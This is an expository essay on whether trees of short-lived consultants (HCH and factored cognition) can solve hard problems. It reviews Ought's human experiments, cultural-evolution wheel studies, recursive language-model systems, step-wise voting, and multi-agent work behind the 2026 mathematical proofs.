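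Players began to use square brackets and strikethrough in their notes to show newcomers what to skip. On one problem, they spent several turns tidying the document and writing out next steps. Ought listed three habits that seemed to help: spending part of a turn preparing the next player's turn, writing tests for each part of the program, and keeping a task list that showed which tasks were ready to start. Most people needed several attempts to learn these habits, because at first they tried to get as far as they could by themselves.

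The organisers concluded only that relay with inexperienced players is probably less efficient than working alone. They hadn't run a careful comparison, and practised teams might have done better. Some participants could not have solved the problems even with unlimited time, so dividing the work may not have caused every failure. Players also had no reason to trust code from strangers, who sometimes introduced bugs. Ben Goldhaber, who led the project, later said that he hadn't learned much from it about the larger question, since the choice of problems, the teams or the software could each have caused the poor results.

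John Wentworth, who compared HCH to a bureaucracy, gave a much bleaker account, based on what one participant had told him. According to the participant, players had about five minutes each, which they spent catching up. They kept repeating work, and progress was mostly not cumulative. Eventually somebody, usually the same person, would ignore the notes and solve the whole problem in one turn. Wentworth thought this broadly matched the organisers' report, but the report gives a limit of ten minutes, describes several chains in which players did build on one another's work, and doesn't mention a lone solver. Only four problems were solved, so at most four can have ended that way.

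Before anyone had played relay, Rohin Shah predicted that the fifth person might see the answer to a 45-minute problem and ignore the first four people's work. For one harder problem, he expected relay to take more than 50 times as long as working alone, or over 1,500 turns. He would have been much more hopeful if each player had 30 minutes.

### Improving a wheel without understanding it

People working in turns can do much better when each of them can measure progress. In *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* (2019), Maxime Derex and colleagues asked people in Lille to make a wheel roll faster down a one-metre sloping track. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could slide along it. A wheel is easier to set spinning when its weights are close to the hub. Unbalanced weights can give it a quicker start, but unbalancing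 them means moving at least one outwards, so the best setting is hard to guess.

Participants worked in chains of five. Each person had five attempts, then passed on their last two settings and the resulting speeds. In one version they could also pass on a theory of up to 340 characters about what made the wheel fast. The wheel had four spokes with 12 positions each, giving 12⁴ = 20,736 possible settings, and a chain had only 25 attempts. Even so, the fourth person in a chain typically came close to the wheel's top speed of 154 metres an hour. Derex and colleagues concluded that people can improve a device over several generations without understanding how it works. They also found that inherited theories could be wrong and discourage people from exploring.

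A team in Lyon repeated part of the experiment and came to a different conclusion, that people's reasoning about the device matters too. Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, then tried it in Gothenburg with 90 people in 18 chains. Speed rose by about 0.87 metres an hour with each attempt, or 21 over a whole chain, on a wheel that could reach 210. The written theories also improved over the first four people in each chain, and better theories went with faster wheels. (The fifth person's theories were worse, perhaps because they knew nobody would read them.)

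The original claim that people didn't understand the wheel rested on a quiz in which they compared pairs of wheels. Högberg and colleagues found no link between quiz scores and speed, and argued that the quiz tests a different skill from the one people had practised. This weakens the original claim but doesn't prove that people understood the wheel. Speed and theories both improved along the chain, so the link between them doesn't show that the theories made the wheels faster.

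The wheel gave everyone an immediate score, so someone who knew no physics could try two settings and keep the faster one. The relay players had no such score, because Project Euler checks only the final answer, and nobody can easily tell whether a half-written program is better than the previous version. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a 2024 review of laboratory studies, describes similar chains in which people improved paper aeroplanes, baskets and stone hand-axes. Progress was more likely when people could teach or talk to one another, and in larger or partly connected groups. In some studies, though, copying whatever had worked best was enough.

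Hugh's copies would resemble the wheel-builders when adjusting an orbit to fit a table of measurements, since each copy can see whether the fit has improved. They would be more like the relay players when looking for a theory of gravity, because a half-finished theory may predict nothing. Improving the wheel was also a small problem. Chains almost reached the wheel's maximum possible speed within 20 attempts, and one person with 25 attempts might have done just as well.

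### Trees of 90-second tasks

Every player in relay could see the original problem, whereas a consultant in HCH sees only the question they receive. To test this arrangement, Ought built a web app called Mosaic, which showed each participant one small workspace and let them send sub-questions to others. In late 2018, Ought ran seven one-hour sessions with seven to ten people each, from the AI company OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In all but one session, participants answered reading questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test. They usually had 90 seconds per workspace.

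A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours when people passed the work to one another, so the groups finished only a few of the questions they tried. Ought thought they could have answered many or even all of them with more time. It described factored cognition as "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and doubted that the sessions had reached the hardest part of the problem. The participants could have answered every question alone, so the sessions measured how much longer a task takes when it is split up, and couldn't show whether a group can do something that none of its members can.

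The time limit was a poor way to keep tasks small because it made people frantic, so Ought came to prefer limiting text, for example to 400 characters in and out of each workspace. Participants also needed shared rules, such as whether to use all their allotted time or return some of it. Making people split sub-questions that would obviously have split well wasted effort, so Ought added "oracles" to answer these directly. Oracles were participants with full background information and no time limit, and they left the sub-questions that were less certain to split well to everyone else.

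### From writing answers to judging them

In March 2019, Ought switched from asking groups to produce answers to asking them to judge answers from experts. Instead of listing the nouns in a sentence, for example, a participant might have to choose the better answer from "dog" and "cat". Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons for the change. If experts or AI systems can already answer a question well, a tree doesn't need to repeat their work. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, as with a Sudoku. Trees that produced answers to interesting questions also grew extremely large.

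In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a reviewer thought of a music album without reading more than 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review. One gave an honest answer, while the other tried to make a wrong answer look convincing. Neither could misquote the review. The judge could ask up to six questions. Both experts answered each one, and a new judge had to decide which expert to believe. If every judge used all six questions, three further levels would require 6 + 36 + 216 = 258 more decisions.

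Trees that judged answers therefore became too large as well. One ran for more than two months, with 42 sub-questions and 195 assignments for 22 people, and still had no answer to its top-level question. Ought then let the two experts agree to explore only one branch and accept each other's answers on the rest.

Ought had also hoped that players would discover good strategies by trying to win, but most of the strategies they found worked only for music reviews or exploited the rules of the game. One proposal was that the judge should always ask the experts what procedure to use to choose between the answers, and then follow it. This meta-question relies on the honest expert to work out how to split the problem. None of the proposals seemed sufficient by itself. Ought concluded that a few people would have to work on strategies full time, preferably people who knew some probability and logic.

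The move made sense for overseeing AI, where a model can supply the answers, but it meant the later experiments no longer tested whether short-lived novices could make discoveries.

### One step of an argument at a time

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) describes the last and most carefully analysed of these experiments. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was at least 90 per cent likely to be true, or at least 90 per cent likely to be false. Whether or not the claim was true, the expert then built an argument for it using sub-claims and quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument.

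Each judge saw only one step of an argument. Some saw a sub-claim, with up to 200 characters of supporting quotations and 200 of rebuttal, and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others saw the main claim and had to assume that the sub-claims were true. At least four people judged each step, and the method accepted a claim only if every step passed. Ought analysed 2,722 judgments on arguments about 49 reviews.

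| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | Accepted claims that were true | Verdicts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 8% | 100% | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 36% | 82% | 65% |
| One step of an argument with sub-claims | 42% | 91% | 69% |

Judges who saw only the claim were guessing, and they accepted almost none. With sub-claims, the method accepted ten of the 24 true claims and only one of the 25 false ones, which made it right 69 per cent of the time. This is a modest improvement, since rejecting every claim would have been right 51 per cent of the time.

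Even that figure is generous, because Ought chose the rules for combining judgments after seeing the data. These rules set which judgment to use for each step, such as the lowest or the median, and how high it had to be for the step to pass. With another reasonable choice of rules, the share of correct verdicts fell to 59 per cent. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and on average they rated most claims, even false ones, as more likely true than false.

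The comparison between the last two rows matters most for HCH, because HCH depends on extra levels helping. The difference is only four percentage points, and Ought didn't regard it as established. Some judges in the version with sub-claims also saw more text, which should have given that version an advantage.

The mistakes are more informative than the totals. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations included the phrases "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which sound like descriptions of teenagers. Anyone who read the whole review would have known that they were immature adults, since one had graduated from college, but the evidence was scattered and didn't fit into a 200-character rebuttal. Another false claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread abroad despite a ban in China. Its sub-claims were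 that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. Judges missed that he was excited about its artistic treatment of history. No quotation could expose the error, because the review didn't mention him being glad that the political message had spread.

True claims could fail for a similar reason. A reviewer may convey over a whole paragraph that a film is good without stating it in any single sentence. Ought expected larger trees to help with such cases, and wanted to let the second expert explain objections instead of only quoting.

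Larger trees would also need more reliable judges. If judges wrongly reject one sound step in ten, an argument with four sound steps passes about 66 per cent of the time, but one with 50 passes only 0.5 per cent of the time. Ought could reduce such errors by asking several different people about each step, but this isn't possible in a tree of exact copies of one person.

### A prediction that nobody tested

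Rafael Harth put the chance at 85 per cent that Ought would fail to get a tree to solve a textbook's hardest exercises, assuming participants who were new to the subject and had at most 30 minutes each. He had no inside knowledge of Ought's plans. Before writing the essays, he would have put the chance of failure at 50 to 60 per cent.

Ought's published list of results from the project contains no such success, but Ought had given up this line of work before Harth made the prediction. Harth's *Preface to the Sequence on Factored Cognition* appeared on 30 November 2020, and Ought had finished its judging experiments at the end of 2019. The list's last experiment with people is the one on film reviews, and its newest entries, from 2022, are tools for writing programs that combine calls to language models. The prediction came true, but this is no evidence for Harth's argument, because Ought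 never made the attempt.

Ought turned to Elicit, a research assistant that first helped people make forecasts and later helped them find and summarise academic papers. In a 2022 question-and-answer session, Ought said that choosing a task for the human experiments had been about as hard as designing the method. When a group failed, Ought had difficulty telling whether the method was wrong or the task unsuitable, and the findings seemed "brittle". With a product that had real users, Ought at least knew which tasks mattered. Elicit still splits questions into small steps, but language models carry them out.

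One commenter also expected Harth's prediction to come true but thought amplification might still work. A small number of people would probably fail at a textbook's hardest exercises without extra tricks, such as automatic splitting or the reuse of earlier answers. The commenter thought Ought had tried tasks where success would have been strong evidence for the method but failure would have shown little.

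### How small groups could test a large tree

Nobody can test a tree of a billion people directly. In October 2019, more than 60 participants were working a combined total of over 150 hours a week on Ought's experiments. If each consultant gets 30 minutes and can ask ten questions, a full tree with four levels needs 1,111 people and 556 hours, which would take less than four weeks at that rate. A tree with six levels would take about seven years, and cousin_it's tree with ten levels would take about 71,000 years.

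Experiments with a few dozen people can't use some of the methods that defenders of HCH rely on. So few people can't try a thousand techniques on the same problem or spend 99 per cent of their effort on checking, and they can't stand in for exact copies of someone who has trained for the work. The failure of 41 strangers to find a bug is therefore weak evidence that 41 copies of a skilled programmer would fail, and even weaker evidence that a tree would fail if it could assign a thousand copies to write tests.

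Some difficulties arise at every level of a tree, whatever its size. Each person has to understand a question in the time available, choose what to ask next, and use short answers. Small groups can study each of these difficulties. The experiments with film reviews found that a short extract can mislead a careful reader. Adding readers doesn't solve this problem if they all see the same extract.

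A more ambitious test uses an expert as an oracle. A novice gets 30 minutes and ten questions to solve the hardest exercise in a textbook. The expert correctly answers any question that is easier than the exercise, but doesn't suggest what to ask. The expert stands in for a whole subtree that works perfectly, so the test needs two people instead of millions. If able and well-trained novices usually fail, adding levels below them won't help, since no subtree could give better answers than the expert's. If they usually succeed, and keep succeeding as the exercises get harder, Harth's ceiling is probably wrong. The remaining risk would then be mistakes in the lower levels, which this test can't detect because the expert is always right.

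## AI models in the place of the human consultants

Ought's experiments had at most a few dozen people working at once. A program can start a thousand copies of a language model within minutes, and researchers have begun to build question-answering trees from them.

A language model resembles a consultant because it can use only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, could take in 272,000 tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, so this is roughly 200,000 words, which would take a person about 13 hours to read. A new instance starts with an empty window and has no information about the work in progress except what somebody puts in that window.

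In some ways models suit the scheme better than people do. A program can save the text in an instance's window, copy it and resume from it later, so engineers could build strong HCH as Christiano described it. Models also usually generate their words partly at random, so two instances can give different answers to the same question, which exact copies of Hugh can't do.

Human consultants and AI models differ most in the knowledge they start with. Hugh begins the day knowing algebra and school geometry, whereas a language model has been trained on a large part of what people have written, including textbooks on calculus and general relativity. If someone asks it for a theory of gravity, it can reproduce Einstein's. Experiments with models can therefore test how well a tree splits work, passes on notes and catches mistakes, but they are a poor test of whether novices can reach an expert's knowledge.

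### Early experiments

In the first amplification experiments, published in 2018, Christiano and colleagues used a fixed program in place of the human, which left open who would find the way to split a question. They used five computational tasks. In one, the model receives a rule for shuffling 64 numbered items and must work out where an item ends up after up to 64 shuffles. A question about 64 shuffles splits easily into where the item is after 32 shuffles and where an item starting from that position is after 32 more.

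The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as one that trained on correct answers, though each question took about twice as much computing. Ordinary training used tens of millions of solved examples, while amplification used only tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question. This is encouraging for tasks that people can split but can't solve. However, the programmers already knew a way to split every question, and Christiano and colleagues wrote that the experiments provide no evidence about whether people can also split interesting real tasks.

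In 2023 researchers at Anthropic tried splitting ordinary questions into sub-questions written in natural language. They compared a model that reasoned step by step in one context window with one that answered each sub-question in a separate window and then combined the answers. Using separate windows made the model's stated reasoning more faithful, meaning that the written steps were a better guide to what had produced the answer, but it also reduced accuracy somewhat. One way to test faithfulness is to alter the steps and see whether the answer changes. An instance that sees only a sub-question can't be swayed by misleading hints elsewhere in the question or make use of helpful ones.

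### Pointers and summaries

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system much closer to strong HCH, in which a model can work on texts far longer than its context window. The system stores the text and gives the first instance only its length, its opening and instructions for accessing the rest. The instance then writes short programs that search the text, read parts of it, or send a part to another instance with a question. The system also stores the replies, and the first instance receives only a short extract of whatever its programs print. The name of a stored text works as a pointer, because an instance can pass it on without reading the text.

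Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5 on four kinds of task, each scored out of 100. The first requires facts from several of 1,000 documents, which together are far too long for the model's context window. The second involves answering questions about large computer programs. The third involves sorting nearly every entry in a long list into categories and combining the results, and the fourth involves comparing nearly every pair of entries.

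| Method | Documents | Programs | List | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 0 | 24 | 44 | 0.1 |
| Repeated summaries | 70.5 | 58 | 46 | 0.1 |
| Pointers, no helpers | 88 | 58 | 36 | 43.9 |
| Pointers, one level of helpers | 91.3 | 62 | 56 | 58 |
| Pointers, two levels | 92 | 66 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| Pointers, three levels | 92 | 58 | 58 | 76 |

For the documents, nearly all the improvement came from pointers, and helpers added only a few points. An ordinary coding agent that kept the documents in a file did slightly better still, scoring 94. Helpers mattered more when the task required reading and judging almost everything, as with the list and the pairs. They ran on a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, and might have added more if they had been as capable as the first instance.

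Repeated summarizing is the closest method in these experiments to Ought's relay. When the window fills up, a model writes a summary and continues from that alone, losing whatever the summary leaves out. This worked fairly well for finding facts but failed completely on the pairs, because no short summary can hold every detail that a later comparison might need. A very small model wrote GPT-5's summaries to save money, which put the method at a disadvantage. With Qwen3-Coder, the gap was only 38 to 46 on documents, but it was still 0.3 to 17.3 on pairs. So pointers seem to fix part of what Rafael Harth called the translation problem.

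AI models help less with the alternating problem, the limit on how often a consultant can switch between choosing questions and reading answers. An instance can write a loop that asks the same question about each of 10,000 entries, so it is no longer limited to ten questions. But each time it reads the results and decides what to do next, it uses some of its context window. If each such turn takes 2,000 tokens, a window of 272,000 tokens lets the instance change its plan only 136 times, though each turn can start any amount of work lower in the tree. That may be too few turns to find a theory of gravity, even though it is plenty for counting entries in a list.

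Models can also learn to work this way with fairly little training. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on 1,000 examples of a larger model splitting up texts, and its scores on the four unrelated test tasks rose by a median of 28 per cent. This supports Rohin Shah's argument that a tree can benefit a great deal from training its human once, before anyone makes copies.

Adding levels helps less reliably. Three levels did worse than two on the questions about programs. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated the main experiments with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2 and found that, with deeper trees, the models could send out unnecessary sub-questions, stop following the required format and run up huge costs. Ought had the same trouble when it made people split questions that didn't need splitting. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies a stricter arrangement,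 almost the same as weak HCH, in which each instance sees only its own sub-problem and returns only an answer.

### A million steps without a mistake

A large tree also needs a way to handle mistakes. If each step of a task succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time, the chance that a thousand steps all succeed is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. For a million steps it is about 1 in 10⁴³⁴. Making the steps smaller doesn't help by itself, because there are then more steps that can fail.

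In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) avoided errors by voting on each step. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Leading models of the time could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks, but their success rate collapsed with more.

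In the new system, an instance received the current position, chose one move and wrote down the resulting position. Other instances answered the same question until one answer led every other by k votes. The program discarded replies with warning signs such as the wrong format, because an instance that gets the format wrong is more likely to have chosen the wrong move. The system used fairly small models and completed the whole puzzle without an error.

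Suppose an instance is right with probability p, all the wrong answers are the same, and instances err independently. The right answer then wins the vote with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion steps, so a run of a million steps is free of errors 99.9 per cent of the time. The next table shows what it takes to have at least a 99 per cent chance of finishing the 20-disk puzzle without a mistake.

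| Chance that one instance is right | Lead needed (k) | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 3 |
| 99% | 5 | 5 |
| 90% | 9 | 11 |
| 60% | 46 | 230 |
| 51% | 462 | 23,100 |

Voting works even with quite unreliable instances, as long as each is right clearly more than half the time. Small steps keep the chance of a right answer high and let the instances outvote each mistake before any of them builds on it. If they voted on complete solutions instead, almost none of those solutions would be correct, so voting would be of little use.

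When instances are right less than half the time, voting makes a correct answer less likely. If 60 per cent of instances make the same mistake, a vote that runs until one answer leads by 46 picks the right answer about once in 100 million tries. Instances can easily share a mistake when they all see the same misleading text, like the judges in Ought's film experiment who took "slumming brats" for teenagers. Voting is useless among exact copies of Hugh, who would all vote the same way.

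Votes are also hard to count when no two answers are alike. Two instances that choose the same move write the same thing, but two that propose a theory of gravity won't. Meyerson and colleagues suggest using another model to decide which answers mean the same, though that model can also make mistakes.

The puzzle also came already divided into moves. Meyerson and colleagues assumed that somebody had defined the steps, and left open how to find a good split automatically. They showed that a million short-lived workers can perfectly carry out a plan they are given, much as de Prony's workers could fill in his tables of logarithms.

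### More speed or more ability

Agents are models that can use tools and work on a task over many steps. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, across 260 combinations of models, teams and tasks. All had the same tools, instructions and computing budgets, so the comparison was a fair test of organisation. A team's performance depended on whether its way of working suited the task, and a badly matched team lowered performance. More capable models improved results under every arrangement.

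In experiments on building applications, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that each agent had to process the least text when there were about eight agents. Beyond that, coordination added more text than the extra agents saved. A tree with free labour could ignore how much text is processed, and a bigger team might still have built a better application.

The journalism site Understanding AI gives more direct evidence in *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, going from one agent to ten brought most of the benefit. A hundred agents were well ahead after two hours, but teams of ten or thirty caught up when they had longer, so the extra agents mostly made the work faster.

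The Oxford researcher Toby Ord estimated how much faster copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finish a task when they work together. If N agents are N^λ times as fast as one, Ord estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7, so a hundred agents would be 10 to 25 times as fast as one. The low end matches the guess, from the discussion of John Wentworth's post, that a team's output grows with the square root of its size. Economists get similar figures for human teams, so being copies of the same model doesn't seem to have made the agents unusually good at working together.

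In a study from Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley, however, teams of agents scored higher on some tests than single agents that had plenty of time, and finished one task that a single agent never did, according to Understanding AI. Teams helped most on long tasks where they could check their progress along the way. The wheel-builders in Lille could also do this, unlike Ought's relay programmers. The study's result is based on only a few tasks, so it is too early to tell how often a team can do something that one long-lived agent can't.

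### How the proofs of 2026 came about

In 2026 AI models proved results that mathematicians had sought for decades, and they did so under very different arrangements.

| Result | Who worked on it | How much work |
|---|---|---|
| More zeros of the zeta function on the line (August) | About 60 instances of Claude, coordinated by another | 31 million tokens, including a failed first session |
| Navier–Stokes (September) | Groups of OpenAI agents, about 10,000 in the successful one | 88 hours and about 130 billion tokens |
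| Hundreds of open problems (October) | Mostly one agent with one prompt | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result |
| The Riemann hypothesis (November) | One mathematician working with Claude | About six weeks |

The August result concerns the Riemann zeta function, which describes how the prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis states that all the zeros of this function that matter for the primes lie on one line. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how an unreleased Claude model raised the share known to lie on the line from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. The November proof has since raised it to 100 per cent. An employee who wasn't a mathematician had asked Claude to attempt the hypothesis itself. Claude first tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. When asked to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about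 60 more instances of Claude.

Anthropic published an unusually clear breakdown of what those instances did. Two developed the key mathematical ideas, and 13 supplied them with further ideas. Thirty tried to develop new ideas and failed, 13 checked the arguments, and two helped to write the paper. The central step combined recent work by four mathematicians with a paper from 2000 by a fifth. Hugh's tree would need the same kind of connection to link gravity with curved geometry. But the instances don't seem to have found theirs by cutting the problem into small pieces. Most of them were making separate attempts or checking arguments, and the main ideas came together in two of the instances.

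Communication played a larger part in the work on Navier–Stokes. The problem asks whether, under the standard equations for fluids, a smoothly moving fluid can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's agents proved that it can when a smooth force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that agents could exchange messages within their group. Researchers gave different groups different versions of the problem and encouraged a variety of approaches. Later, they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and put them into new instructions for the others. The group that found the proof had received such instructions.

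These collected insights were a kind of hand-over note, and they seem to have worked. Unlike Ought's notes, they had readers who were already experts and had days to use them. The agents also did far more thinking than talking. They sent 2.7 million messages while writing 130 billion tokens, or about 48,000 tokens (36,000 words) per message.

People made several of the main decisions. After about 100 agents took some 50 hours to settle a related question about frictionless fluids, the researchers judged that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising problem, moved agents to it and gave them the new result. Both that result and the final proof also built on a long history of human work. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, OpenAI's proof relied heavily on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. They combined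 infinitely many layers, each of which behaves well, into a fluid flow that breaks down, but the force in their version wasn't smooth enough.

The proof may not have needed 10,000 agents. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, said that 1,000 might have done nearly as well, and that the company hadn't run the comparison because of the expense. Brown attributed less than 10 per cent of the success to the teamwork and the rest to the strength of the underlying model.

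The October results support this view. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 open problems and published 722 manuscripts on 372 of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved about 63 per cent of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27 per cent. One result concerns the zeros in the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians already knew to lie in a band centred on the hypothesis's line. The model proved that none lie within an eighth of the band's width of either edge, which was a huge advance at the time. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing per result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate this at 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000, which rules out anything like 10,000 agents per problem.

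OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, thinks people should treat this description as unverified until they can use the model themselves. His doubt is about how the model found the proofs, so it matters here even where a computer has verified them. The proof about the strips and one about a case of the Hodge conjecture were exceptions to the standard procedure, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

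Relying on a single prompt was new. When OpenAI (2026) attempted ten research problems in February, people had to guide the models by hand, and the company thought at least five of the attempts were probably correct. The prompt for another of its proofs included an instruction to delegate work to as many as 64 agents in parallel, according to Scientific American. Working in parallel is a known way to reduce false proofs, so some of the benefit there probably came from checking.

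Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in a long collaboration of about six weeks. Alpöge released the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, and independent specialists confirmed it the next day. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the search towards certain approaches while Claude proposed and developed arguments, and that Claude did more of the work over time. Claude also made specific mathematical choices, such as the length of a chain of operations called theta lifts (IBTimes UK, *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?*, 2026). Alpöge has said that he doesn't yet understand every argument in the proof.

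This looks a little like the team in iterated amplification, with a person coordinating a model. But Christiano and colleagues expected the person to supply the judgement at every stage, and here the person could no longer follow all of the work. That was acceptable because Lean checked it, but someone who used the same arrangement to choose an economic policy would have no such check.

None of these arrangements was an HCH tree. The OpenAI agents could talk to others in their group over several days, and Alpöge kept what he learned for six weeks. Brown told interviewers that earlier attempts to make agents cooperate had involved too much hand-holding, and OpenAI's newer agents create their own structures to fit the task. Wentworth had expected copies of himself to do much the same.

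### Expertise from training

Although three hours is well within a consultant's day, the October results are probably not good evidence for short lifetimes, because models produce text very quickly. Someone talking nonstop at 150 words a minute would need 83 hours to say a million tokens and about 1,670 hours to say 20 million. If Leech and colleagues' estimate is right, an average result took as many words as a person could speak in two working weeks to ten months. Some of those words may have gone to parallel attempts, but a consultant with 15 minutes, or even a day, can't do nearly that much thinking.

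At the same speaking rate, the 130 billion tokens behind the Navier–Stokes proof come to about 5,400 working years. Cousin_it's ten-level tree has hundreds of times as much labour. The agents needed far less because training had already given each of them a mathematical education that no one-day consultant could acquire, which lifted what Benjamin Jones calls the burden of knowledge. They could also read a stored copy of the internet.

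So the results do support part of the case for HCH, by showing that fresh copies of a very well-educated thinker can make major discoveries from a library and a short brief. They also weaken the idea that expert intuition requires a human career. A large part of what mathematicians mean by intuition is knowing which familiar ideas belong together. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, told Hindustan Times, in *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026), that the October proof about the strips used many ideas people had toyed with but hadn't had the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together.

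But the models got that ability from training, not from consulting one another. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers over a vast number of examples, and nobody had to put the skill into words, much as Wei Dai had suggested when discussing Ramanujan. Hugh's copies have no equivalent of this training. The success of trained models is therefore compatible with the view that a tree of novices would fail, and may even support it slightly, since the October results depended far more on a stronger model than on a larger team.

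A fairer test of Christiano's estimate would use models that know no more than Hugh does. Researchers could train a model only on texts written before calculus, give it the archive of measurements up to 1900, and compare a tree of its instances with one instance that runs for a long time and keeps its notes. But the model would have far less training text than today's models get, and might reason poorly for that reason alone. If the tree then failed, researchers would find it hard to tell whether short lifetimes caused the failure or the model would have failed under any arrangement.
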